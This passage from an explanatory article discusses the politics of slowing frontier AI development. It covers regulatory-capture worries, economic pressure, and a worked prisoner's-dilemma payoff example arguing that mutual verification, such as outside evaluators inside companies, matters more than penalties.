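Others fear how governments and companies would use the power to control AI research. Rules could protect the largest companies from competition, which is one reason some critics distrust those companies' warnings about AGI. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". A government that could decide who may automate AI research could also keep that ability for itself.

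Money adds to the pressure. Shares in AI companies fell after the September statements, and Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Politicians might hesitate to slow an industry that so much of the economy depends on. Resistance to a slowdown would probably grow as companies invest more, but it wouldn't show that continuing is safe.

Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slowed down but fears that the others would take advantage. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gains 12 and the other gains nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement to slow down would need penalties for cheating.

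The calculation changes if racing could destroy the company along with everyone else. If racing alone has a 20% chance of wiping out the gain, it is worth 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, which is less than the 10 from slowing down together. Neither company would then want to cheat if it was confident the other was slowing down, though each would still race if it expected the other to. Executives who believe their own warnings may therefore need reliable ways to check on one another more than they need punishments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals don't. If other companies did the same, each would have better evidence about whether the rest were keeping their word.
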